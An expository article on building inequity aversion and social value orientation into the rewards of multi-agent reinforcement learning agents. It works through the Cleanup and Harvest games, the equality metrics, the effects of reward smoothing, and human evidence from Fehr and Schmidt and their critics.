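# Inequity aversion and social value orientation as designed rewards in multi-agent learning

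## Social dilemmas for learning agents and the rewards added to them

Inequity aversion and social value orientation are two accounts of how much people care about what others receive. Inequity aversion comes from behavioural economics, where it helps explain why people in laboratory games give away money they could keep. Social value orientation comes from social psychology and places people on a scale from self-interest to concern for others. Since 2018, researchers who train groups of AI agents have built both into the agents' rewards, mostly in small video games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The agents then often cooperate, but it is harder to say what their cooperation is evidence of. That depends on how they learn, what the games reward, and where the extra reward is added.

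### Learning among other learners

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. It then adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor slightly below 1. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used a default of 0.99. At that rate, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

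With several agents the usual model is a Markov game. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a list of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the odds of the next state from the present state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each agent. Usually no agent sees the whole state. Agent i tries to maximise the expected value of

r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + …

where r_i(t) is its reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Its reward depends on what everyone does, so its best policy depends on theirs, and theirs keep changing because they are learning too. Leibo and colleagues let each agent treat the others as part of the environment. Such an agent never reasons about what would happen if everybody behaved as it does. It only finds out what has paid so far.

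### What makes a game a social dilemma

In the simplest social dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). Leibo and colleagues require that R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and that players have at least one of two motives to defect. Greed (T > R) means that exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one. Fear (P > S) means that defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one. The Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) has both motives, Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0) has only greed, and Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1) has only fear.

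In a game of a thousand steps, cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single action, and it is a matter of degree. Leibo and colleagues therefore choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires a beam at its rival, and set thresholds on it to classify policies as cooperative or defecting. They then play the policies against each other and check whether the average returns satisfy the social dilemma inequalities. If they do, the game is a sequential social dilemma. By picking the measure and the thresholds, the researcher makes a small judgement about what counts as cooperation before any agent has learned anything.

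Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to N players. Write C(k) for the average payoff of an agent that cooperates while k of the others do, and D(k) for the payoff of one that defects. The conditions become:

- C(N − 1) > D(0): universal cooperation beats universal defection.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): cooperating in company beats cooperating alone.
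- D(k) > C(k) when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

A plot of the two curves against k is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if defecting is always the best policy over a short enough horizon. The two games used most in this literature are both intertemporal dilemmas.

### Cleanup and Harvest

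Five agents move around a grid, typically for 1,000 steps, and each sees a window of 15 by 15 squares. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Every agent also has a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, and a miss subtracts nothing. There are no other rewards.

In Cleanup the apples grow in an orchard, and a river at some distance feeds it. On each step new waste enters the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. The dirtier the river, the slower the apples grow, and beyond a threshold none grow at all. An episode starts just past that threshold, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. The cleaning beam has a short range. An agent that wants to use it has to leave the orchard, and cleaning itself pays nothing. (Anyone who looks up the rules will find a slip in the supplement to the 2018 paper, where the formula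 makes apples grow faster as waste rises. The main text has it the right way round.)

In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples are within two squares of the empty spot. With three or more, the chance is 0.05 per step, an average wait of about 20 steps. With two it is 0.02, and with one it is 0.005, an average wait of 200 steps. With none it is zero, so an area that the agents have stripped stays bare until the episode ends. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant called HarvestPatch, in which the apples grow in separate patches and a patch never regrows after agents eat its last apple.

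Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which some agents have to give up reward to provide a resource that everyone shares. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which the resource already exists and each agent has to hold back from taking it. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt both games for faster hardware, with somewhat different layouts, and drew Schelling diagrams for them using cooperators trained on the whole group's reward and defectors trained on their own. The diagrams showed greed in Cleanup and fear in the open version of Harvest. Cleanup's river needs at least three cleaners, and once it has them, an extra agent does better by staying among the apples. In open Harvest, an agent does best by holding back as long as everyone else does, but a single defector takes the last apples and the patches die. Harvest agents therefore mainly need assurance that the others will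 hold back, while a Cleanup group needs some members to accept the worse job.

### Why agents that learn from their own reward fail

Hughes and colleagues name two obstacles. One is collective action, since even an agent that understood the game perfectly could gain by letting others do the work or show restraint. The other is temporal credit assignment, the problem of connecting an action with a consequence that comes much later.

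A Cleanup agent that happens to clean the river early in training gets a reward of 0 for doing so. The apples it made possible appear later and elsewhere, and the agents that stayed in the orchard eat most of them, so its own rewards don't show that cleaning was useful. In Harvest, the immediate reward encourages the wrong action. If one apple is left, with four empty squares close enough to regrow, eating it gives a reward of 1 immediately. Leaving it brings a new apple after about 50 steps on average, and with four other agents around, the agent that waited has perhaps a one in five chance of getting it.

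In McKee and colleagues' runs, selfish populations did not learn to cooperate reliably in either game, even though agents could fine each other with a beam. Their returns were negative at first because they fined each other so often, but they soon learned to stop fining. This is to be expected, because only the agent that fines gives up reward to do so, while everyone benefits if the target behaves better. Punishing is therefore itself a public good, which a selfish agent leaves to others.

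In Guo and colleagues' more recent SocialJax versions, agents that learned from their own reward ended with a return of 0 in Cleanup and 67 in open Harvest. Agents that all received the group's reward reached 970 and 420. The best Cleanup result, 1,780, came from rewarding each agent half as much for another agent's apple as for its own. Full sharing makes it hard for an agent to tell which rewards its own actions caused. Part of the failure in these games is therefore a learning problem, which makes it harder to interpret the failure as simply a moral deficit.

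Selfish learners do not always exhaust the orchard. An older version of Harvest had a beam that removed its target from play for a while and imposed no fine. *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work in which agents playing this version first explored, then stripped the trees, and finally learned to shoot rivals out of the game. This left few enough harvesters for the apples to grow back, although no agent had learned restraint.

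The dilemma does not depend on one training algorithm, since language models with no training on these rewards also face it. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models in extended versions of both games, in teams of five copies of the same model that replayed the same map five times. Each agent saw only its own score. In the river game, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning in nearly every team, and one agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." In the harvesting game, every team exhausted the orchard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, kept it alive much longer than the rest, until its agents concluded that saving apples only left more for their rivals. In a mixed team, a single Claude agent kept the river clean enough for everybody and earned far less than it had among its own copies.

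### Scoring a group

No single number describes how a group has done. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), by Julien Perolat and colleagues, introduced the measures that most later work uses. Collective return is the total given payoff that the group earns in an episode. (Some papers divide it by the number of steps or agents, so raw figures from different papers do not compare.) The equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

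E = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all ordered pairs) / (2N × sum of all R_i)

where R_i is agent i's return. Take five agents in Cleanup, three of whom eat 100 apples each while two clean and eat none. Each eater differs from each cleaner by 100. That makes six pairs, each counted twice, or 1,200 in all. The divisor is 2 × 5 × 300 = 3,000, so the Gini coefficient is 0.4 and the equality score 0.6.

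| Returns of the five agents | Collective return | Equality score |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 300 | 1.0 |
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 300 | 0.6 |
| 300, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 300 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.0 |

With five agents and no negative returns, the equality score cannot fall below 0.2, so a score of 0.3 means that one agent takes close to everything. The score also ignores the total, so a group that collects almost nothing can score a perfect 1 if its members collect equal amounts. Scores from groups that fine heavily need careful interpretation, because the formula can give meaningless values when returns are negative. For example, if five agents hold 10 apples each and one of them fines another, the returns become 10, 10, 10, 9 and −40, and the formula gives 41.4.

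### Given and effective payoffs

The idea that people act on something other than the payoffs in front of them has a precise form in the work of the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut. In 1978 they distinguished two tables of payoffs. The given matrix lists what each combination of actions brings each person, considered only for itself. The effective matrix lists the same outcomes after each person has taken the other's into account, and this second table governs behaviour. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, works through an example that happens to be about cleaning. Partners A and B share an apartment that needs it:

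| Who cleans | Given payoffs (A, B) | Effective payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 5 | 8, 8 |
| A only | −6, 3 | −5, 0 |
| B only | 8, 2 | 6, 1 |
| Neither | −1, −5 | 1, −4 |

On the given payoffs, A does better by not cleaning, whatever B does, and B does better by cleaning, whatever A does, so B cleans alone. On the effective payoffs, B still cleans, but A now gets 8 for joining in and 6 for staying out, so both clean. The only change is that A and B value the outcomes differently, since the apartment is just as dirty and the work just as dull as before.

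Kelley and Thibaut listed several such transformations: maximising the other's outcome, maximising the joint outcome, and making the difference between the two smaller or larger. McKee and colleagues carried the scheme over to learning agents, where it becomes an addition:

effective payoff = given payoff + social term

In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) also write the total reward as the environment reward plus a term for an agent's social relations. With inequity aversion, this term lowers the agent's total reward when the agent is ahead of or behind the others in reward. With social value orientation, it lowers the total when the angle representing the split of reward between the agent and others differs from a target angle.

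At each training step, each agent receives its given payoff from the game. The program then computes the social term from all agents' rewards and adds it to that payoff. The learning algorithm receives only the sum, which it uses to estimate how good a situation is and to decide which actions to make more likely. The rules of the game don't change, and researchers still score the group on given payoffs. Agents may also need information that the original game does not reveal. For example, Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe a running sum of every other agent's past rewards.

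In psychology, where the idea originated, an effective matrix for a married couple is a hypothesis about two people, which their behaviour or questionnaire answers might contradict. A designer writes a learning agent's effective payoff into its code, so nobody has to discover whether the agent has the preference.

### The payoff-only claim

The payoff-only claim is that cooperative or fair norms need nothing beyond given payoffs. It can be a claim about origins, that such norms can arise among agents that learn from given payoffs alone, with no moral content added. It can also be a claim about justification, that a norm is worth following only because of the given payoffs it secures for those who live under it.

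The claim about where norms come from and the claim about what justifies them can each be true without the other. The harvesters that shot their rivals out of the orchard arrived at a stable practice from payoffs alone, but few people would call it fair. A rule of taking turns at the river might be justified entirely by the apples it yields, even if no selfish learner discovers it and someone has to teach it. Leibo and colleagues make a related distinction between asking what each agent should do and asking what social effects emerge when agents follow a given learning rule, and they place their own work on the descriptive side. Training runs directly test only the claim about origins. That claim is that norms *can* arise, so one clean success without a social term would support it, while a failure shows only that they did not arise in that game with that algorithm. The conditions taken as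 given also reflect design choices, such as the decision that a fine should take 50 times as much reward from its target as from its user, and selfish agents learn different behavior with a different beam.

Hughes and colleagues chose not to train their agents on the group's joint reward, partly because they wanted to study how altruism emerges in individuals, and a joint reward "assumes away" that emergence. One can raise the same objection to inequity aversion and social value orientation. If agents cooperate only when their reward includes such a term, the result may show something about fairness, or it may only reflect a moral assumption that the designer built in. In the second case, it is unclear how much remains of the claim that norms arise from payoffs alone.

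## What the two formulas say about fairness

A social term is a formula, so anyone can answer part of that question without training agents, by applying the formula to the payoffs of a small game and working out which outcomes it rewards. Without a social term, each player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore get 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

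### Inequity aversion in a single decision

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the inequity aversion model in 1999. If r_1, …, r_N are the given payoffs of N players, the effective payoff of player i is

U_i = r_i − (α / (N − 1)) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where both sums run over every other player j. The α part adds up how far i is behind each player who has more, and the β part how far i is ahead of each player who has less. Hughes and colleagues describe the two parts as simple models of envy and guilt.

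In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and is 5 ahead, so the effective payoff is 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation still gives 3, so cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator once β exceeds 0.4. Defecting is still the better reply to a defector, because it gives 1, while cooperating gives 0 and leaves the player 5 behind, for an effective payoff of −5α. With β above 0.4, the game therefore has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own move. As in Stag Hunt, greed no longer gives a player a reason to defect, but fear of being exploited still does.

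Envy, weighted by α, increases the fear of being exploited. Suppose β is 0.6 and a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. If α is 0, cooperating is better once p exceeds 1/2. If α is 1, p has to exceed 6/7. The penalty depends only on the gap between the players' payoffs, so two players with 1 each incur no penalty, just like two players with 3 each.

Inequity aversion can even reward making everybody poorer. A player with 3 facing one with 5 has an effective payoff of 3 − 2α, so if α is above 1 the player would rather both had 1. Using the fining beam from Cleanup and Harvest would change the outcome from 3 and 5 to 2 and −45. For a player who minds being behind but not being ahead, that is a gain whenever α is above 0.5. Philosophers' levelling-down objection to equality is that closing a gap by taking from the better off, without giving anything to anyone else, hardly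 looks like an improvement.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Those weights would not help in the one-shot game, where defecting against a cooperator would still bring 4.75 and cooperating with a defector would bring −25. Smoothing, discussed below, helps explain why they can work in a game of a thousand steps.

### Social value orientation as a target

McKee and colleagues start from the reward angle

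θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

which is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it is level with the others' average and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, its SVO, and its effective payoff is

U_i = r_i − w × |θ_SVO − θ|

where w sets the strength. With a target of 45°, the two level outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma carry no penalty. In the unequal ones the angle is 0° for the defector and 90° for the cooperator, each 0.785 radians from the target. Cooperating with a cooperator pays once 5 − 0.785w is no more than 3, so once w reaches about 2.55. Cooperating with a defector brings −0.785w against 1 for defecting, and no positive w helps. Again there are two equilibria. (In degrees the threshold would be 0.044, so a value of w means little without its unit.)

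In this game, the 45° penalty is equivalent to inequity aversion with α and β both equal to 0.157w. The two formulas respond differently when the payoffs change, because inequity aversion depends on the difference between payoffs and the angle depends on their ratio. Multiplying every payoff by 10 leaves the critical β at 0.4 but raises the critical w to 25.5. Adding 10 to every payoff also leaves the critical β unchanged, but raises the critical w to about 10, because 15 to 10 is a less unequal ratio than 5 to 0. Inequity aversion therefore gives a gap of five apples the same weight however much everyone has, while the angle penalty gives it less weight when everyone has plenty. People disagree about which is right, so a designer who picks one of these formulas is also choosing a view of fairness.

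Ratios also cause problems around zero. Cleanup starts with no apples, so until an agent eats one, the ratio is zero divided by zero and the program needs an extra rule to set the angle. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness over Equality* that negative rewards are worse. An agent with 10 among others who average −10 has an angle of −45°, and so does an agent with −10 among others who average 10, though the first is doing well at the others' expense and the second is doing badly to their benefit. Heavy fines make negative rewards common early in training.

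### Social value orientation as a weighted sum

Other researchers use the same name and the same angle for a different formula. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, write SVO as

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × average reward of the others

and Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use a version with weights that add up to 1. They present it as the basic SVO model. There is no target here. The agent wants more for itself and more for the others, and φ fixes the exchange rate. This is what the formulas make of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the weighted sum standing in for the whole effective payoff:

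| Own move, other's move | Given payoff | Inequity aversion | 45° penalty | 45° weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.24 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 − 5β | 5 − 0.785w | 3.54 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | −5α | −0.785w | 3.54 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

In the last column cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the better move whatever the other player does, so the dilemma is gone and no trust is needed. But a player with this reward also keeps cooperating with a defector, who collects 5 every time.

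Once φ passes 14°, cooperating with a defector gives a higher reward than defecting, because the other's gain of 4 outweighs the player's own loss of 1. Cooperating with a cooperator gives a higher reward only from about 34°. Between these angles the game is Chicken, and in equilibrium one player cooperates while the other defects. As φ increases, concern for the other's payoff removes the fear first and then the greed, whereas inequity aversion removes the greed and adds to the fear.

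The way the program combines the rewards can undo the result. Mohamed and colleagues multiply the weighted sum by a strength α and add it to the given payoff, so the agent's own reward is counted twice. With φ at 45° and α at 1, the other's reward then has only 0.41 times the weight of the agent's own, the same ratio as an angle of 22.5° in the weighted sum alone. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game of Chicken, and α has to reach 2.83 before cooperation is dominant.

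The two SVO formulas disagree at the ends of the scale as well as in the middle:

| Angle | Target of the penalty formula | Aim of the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | The others have nothing next to the agent | As much as possible for the agent |
| 45° | The agent is level with the others' average | As much as possible for the agent and the others' average together |
| 90° | The agent has nothing next to the others | As much as possible for the others |

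At 90°, an agent with no apples receives no penalty whether the others average 1 apple or 100, so this target is closer to self-denial than to generosity. At 0°, an agent loses reward whenever the others gain some, so the penalty formula does not describe a selfish agent. McKee and colleagues gave a target of 0° to the agents they call individualistic. Unless they switched the penalty off for these agents, the "selfish" populations in their runs were mildly hostile.

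So "prosocial, 45°" refers to an ideal of equality in one set of papers and an ideal of total welfare in another. The 45° weighted sum matches total welfare exactly only for two players. Both formulas use the average of the others' rewards, so in a group of five the weighted sum gives the agent's own apple four times the weight of any other individual's. To count everybody's apples equally, φ would have to be 76°.

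Wei and colleagues keep the two ideals apart, as altruism and fairness, and then join them in one formula:

U = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum. As ρ falls, unequal outcomes lose value, and when ρ is very negative, only the smaller of the two rewards matters. (Their text gives ρ = 0 as the value at which inequality doesn't matter, but the formula is a plain sum only at ρ = 1.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 1/2, mutual cooperation is always worth 3 and mutual defection 1, while an unequal outcome is worth 2.5 at ρ = 1 and 1.25 at ρ = 0.5. Below a ρ of about 0.43, an unequal outcome is worth less than 1, so cooperation is no longer dominant and mutual defection is again a second equilibrium. In this game, a strong enough preference for equality therefore makes cooperation depend on trust again, as it did before the players cared about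 total welfare.

### What smoothing does to the weights

In Cleanup and Harvest two agents rarely eat at the same moment. If the program compared rewards step by step, an agent would be ahead for the one step on which it ate and level again on the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards,

e_i(t) = d × e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

where d is the share of the sum that survives each step. They write d as γλ, the discount factor times a further setting. The effective payoff at step t becomes

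U_i(t) = r_i(t) − (α / (N − 1)) × Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − (β / (N − 1)) × Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

Demir and colleagues give this form. In the β term of the equation printed in the 2018 paper, both smoothed rewards mistakenly carry the index j, so agent i's own smoothed reward is left out of the comparison.

An apple enters r_i once but stays in e_i for many steps, and the penalty for being ahead applies at each step. If the agent is already ahead of everyone and stays there, an extra apple adds a penalty of β, then dβ, then d²β, and so on, for a total of β / (1 − d).

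| Share kept per step (d) | Steps until half is left | Total charge per extra apple | β = 0.05 acts like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2β | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10β | 0.5 |
| 0.975 | 27 | 40β | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100β | 5 |

It is unclear which row applies to the 2018 results, because the published paper gives no value for λ. An earlier version, *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), writes the decay in other symbols and also gives no value. The best clue is a follow-up on the same two games with several of the same authors, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), which states a decay of 0.975 and a discount factor of 0.99. The earlier work probably used the same decay, but that is an inference.

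On that assumption, β = 0.05 is a heavy penalty. The agent discounts later penalties, which reduces the factor of 40 to about 29, but an agent in the lead still incurs a total penalty of about 1.4 for an apple with a reward of 1, so it does better by leaving the apple on the tree. The break-even value of β is about 0.035. Mohamed and colleagues saw a similar effect when they set a strong penalty on being ahead, as their inequity-averse agents stopped eating altogether. After tuning, they chose β = 0.03 for groups of three and of seven, which is just below the break-even value if their sums decay at a similar rate.

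The same arithmetic shows how the term can make cleaning worthwhile. With five agents, β = 0.05 and no discounting, each apple that another agent eats reduces the leader's future penalties by 0.5. An agent that is ahead is therefore rewarded for growing apples that others will eat, at about the time they eat them. For an agent that is behind, α = 5 has the effect of a weight of 200. If it is behind all the others, an apple is worth 1 for itself and 200 for narrowing the gaps. At such weights the payoff from the environment hardly matters, so it would be misleading to describe the agent as self-interested and only slightly envious.

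When nobody eats, smoothing shrinks every agent's reward sum by the same factor. The inequity penalty fades because it depends on the gaps between the sums, but the SVO penalty persists because it depends on their ratio. Suppose one of five Cleanup agents eats the first apple and nobody eats again for 100 steps. Under inequity aversion with β = 0.05, the eater loses 1.8 in all, most of it early on. Under a 45° SVO penalty with w = 0.1, the value that McKee and colleagues used in Cleanup, it loses 0.08 on every step, or 7.9 in all, if the angle is in radians. Each of the other four loses the same amount because its angle stays at 90°. A weight 25 times smaller than the one-shot threshold can therefore produce a total penalty several times larger than the apple's reward.

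### The designer's choices

The description "the agents are averse to inequity" leaves out most of the design choices in the formulas, and each choice tends to favour some moral view. This doesn't make the formulas bad models.

In all these formulas, agents compare rewards, which here means apples minus fines. Two agents with 60 apples each count as equal even if one spent half the episode cleaning. The formulas don't account for need or for the idea that people deserve more for doing unpleasant work. Raw rewards can also be a poor basis for comparison when some agents have better opportunities than others, which is why Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's rewards to its own range.

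Inequity aversion compares the agent with each of the others separately, while SVO compares it with their average. An agent with 60 apples, among others who have 120, 120, 0 and 0, is exactly at 45° and has no SVO penalty, but its inequity aversion penalty is 30α + 30β. Pairwise comparison suits the view that each individual has a claim against each other individual, while the average suits the view that what matters is one's standing in the group. Neither method counts gaps between the other agents. Under inequity aversion, a cleaner with no apples has a penalty of 100α whether the other four have 100 each or one of them has 400. The formula by Wei and colleagues can count these gaps, because its version for larger groups includes every agent's reward separately. With ρ below 1 and equal weights on the others, an agent's designed reward is also lower when two others have unequal amounts.

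Averaging the others' rewards also makes each individual count for less as the group grows. Mohamed and colleagues tested a purely benevolent term, which adds the others' average reward, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's own. When they tuned for collective return, they chose a weight of 0.01 with three agents and 0.03 with seven. Divided among the others, both weights come to 0.005 per individual. The match may be an accident of the few values they tried, but it would be expected if the best weight per individual doesn't depend on group size.

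The period over which rewards are compared matters because an outcome can be fair over an episode without being fair at every moment. Suppose two agents take turns in shifts of 100 steps, one cleaning while the other eats an apple every ten steps. Their totals are equal, but a sum that keeps 0.975 of its value per step retains only 8% after 100 steps, so by the end of each shift the eater's sum is more than 3 apples ahead and it is penalised. Fast decay therefore favours constant equality and penalises turn-taking, while slow decay favours equality over a whole life, or at least a whole episode. The comparison can also look forward instead of back. A cleaner has low past rewards even when apples are about to grow for it. Comparing past rewards suits a view of fairness as settling accounts, while comparing future ones suits a view of it as equal prospects. Wei and colleagues compare expected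 future returns, and Wang and colleagues tried both directions.

A large α gives most weight to the agent's complaint against those who have more, and a large β to its obligations towards those who have less. Fehr and Schmidt expected α to exceed β in most people. Designers have mostly chosen the weights by trying a range of values. Wang and colleagues note that the 2018 values came from a grid search and describe the approach as hand-crafted. McKee and colleagues picked the value of w that gave the highest collective return in populations of altruists. This is an odd way to set a preference about distribution, because a designer who keeps whichever weight yields the most apples is using total welfare as the standard and treating the agents' concern with who gets what as a means to it.

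Finally, the designer decides which agents get the term. If all of them get it with the same weights, they share a common duty, but if only some do, those agents bear the burden of everyone's cooperation. A reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues asked whether aversion to being ahead makes an agent "very exploitable" once the designer no longer controls the whole group. In the one-shot game, this worry applies more to the weighted sum, because an agent that only dislikes being ahead will still defect against a known defector. Aversion to being ahead is more of a concern in the orchard, where an agent that stops eating while it is ahead leaves the apples to agents without that aversion. Demir and colleagues let the weights differ between agents, on the explicit principle that those with more influence over the environment owe the others more.

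## Evidence from experiments on people

Designers accused of picking a moral view and writing it into code can answer that they took the preferences from people. If people do dislike unequal payoffs, or weigh a stranger's gains against their own at a steady rate, then a social term in the reward describes human motives, and the designer has assumed only that agents resemble people in this respect. The strength of this answer depends on how well the formulas fit human behaviour, and with what weights.

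### Fair in one game, selfish in the next

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) tried to explain why experimental subjects appear fair in some games and selfish in others. They assumed that some people care only about money and that others also dislike inequality, to varying degrees. They otherwise kept the standard economic account, including its assumption that everybody is rational.

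In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share s of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way. If not, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this offers next to nothing. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 60 to 80% of offers were between 40 and 50% of the sum, only about 3% were below 20%, and responders often rejected the low ones. Inequity aversion accounts for the rejections. Accepting a share below one half has an effective payoff of s − α(1 − 2s) and rejecting it has one of 0, so a responder turns down any share smaller than

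α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with an α of 1/3 rejects offers below 20% of the total, and one with an α of 1 rejects offers below a third. No responder rejects an offer of half, however large their α. A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half willingly, while one with a lower β offers the least they think will be accepted.

Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a market game in four countries in which nine proposers bid for the agreement of a single responder, who could take only the best offer. In every country, the responder was getting the whole sum after five or six rounds. This very unequal result fits the inequity-aversion formula for any α and β. A bidder cannot prevent inequality, because somebody else will win the auction anyway, so even a bidder who hates inequality would rather be the winner. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the responder can impose equality alone by rejecting the offer.

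The public goods game resembles Cleanup reduced to a single decision. Each player can put money into a common fund, and every player receives *a* dollars for each dollar in the fund, where *a* is less than 1 but large enough for the group to gain. Across the studies in Fehr and Schmidt's survey, 73% of participants contributed nothing in the final round. But when Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed, about 80% contributed everything.

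In the model, if everyone else contributes, a player who holds back a dollar gains 1 − *a* and moves a dollar ahead of the others, so contributing is worthwhile only if β is at least 1 − *a*. Even players with a β that high stop contributing when too many others free-ride, because contributing then leaves them behind. With four players and *a* = 0.5, one free-rider is enough to stop them. Envy therefore hinders cooperation when players cannot punish each other, but it supports cooperation when they can. A player with a high α will pay to reduce a free-rider's payoff, and selfish players who expect this contribute to avoid it. At the 50-to-1 rate of Cleanup's fining beam, Fehr and Schmidt's condition for a lone punisher in a group of five requires an α of only about 0.09, provided the punisher can match the fine to the gap in payoffs.

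### The weights people have and the weights agents got

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β. Someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead of another person is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. Someone with a β of 1 would burn a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but left these people out because they hardly affect the outcome of these games. They put no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 who is behind will give up a dollar to cost the other person $1.25.

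They then chose a spread of types to match the ultimatum game. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, set it out in full. The last two columns follow from the formula:

| Share of people | α | β | Rejects less than | Offers as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | nothing | 33% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 44% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44% | 50% |

The averages are 0.85 for α and 0.32 for β, but later work suggests less envy. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.64, and a mean β of 0.33. An earlier version, also from 2022, had slightly lower means and found that the estimates vary widely with the experimental task and the kind of participants.

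The variation in β across people matters as much as the average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma discussed earlier, cooperating with a cooperator required a β above 0.4. If everyone had the average β, the population would never cooperate in that game, but a population in which 40% of people have a β of 0.6 sometimes would.

The best weights for the inequity-averse agents of 2018 were an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. That α is higher than the value Fehr and Schmidt assigned to the most envious tenth of the population, and that β is less than a sixth of the human average. Smoothing multiplies both weights by the same factor. At the likely rate of decay, it made β act like 2, which is outside the range Fehr and Schmidt allowed for people. The ratio of α to β is 100 to 1 at any rate of decay, compared with 1.4 to 1 in the meta-analysis. The designers took the form of the term from research on people but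 chose the weights by searching for what worked in the game.

### What Binmore and Shaked objected to

Economists have also disputed whether the evidence supports the shape. The dispute began with Avner Shaked's pamphlet *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005). Shaked then wrote *Experimental economics* (2010) with Ken Binmore, a game theorist with a rival theory of fairness. They used the inequity aversion literature as a case study in how their field could tighten its standards. They argue that the data do not support the claims that Fehr and Schmidt make for the theory.

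The ultimatum game can't confirm the weights in the inequity aversion model because it was used to set them. Binmore and Shaked grant that the model predicts no worse than the assumption that everyone maximises money in the two market games that Fehr and Schmidt analysed and in the public goods game without punishment. But it also predicts little better, and Fehr and Schmidt themselves wrote that the selfish model approximates most people's choices in that public goods game. Among the original games, most of the evidence favouring inequity aversion over the selfish model must therefore come from the public goods game with punishment.

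For that game Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61% of randomly drawn groups of four would contain the people needed to sustain full cooperation. The figure corresponds to groups with at least one member from the last row of the table or at least two from the row above. It depends on two choices that the ultimatum data do not settle:

- In the punishment experiment *a* was 0.4, so an enforcer needs a β of at least 0.6, exactly the value in the table. People who offer half in the ultimatum game reveal only that their β is above 0.5. With 0.55 in the table instead, every ultimatum prediction would be the same and no group would meet the condition.
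- The table pairs high α with high β. Participants usually keep one role throughout an ultimatum experiment, as Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, note in their survey of the field, so the data show the envy of some people and the guilt of others. If the two weights were unrelated, the same rule would give about 22% instead of 61%.

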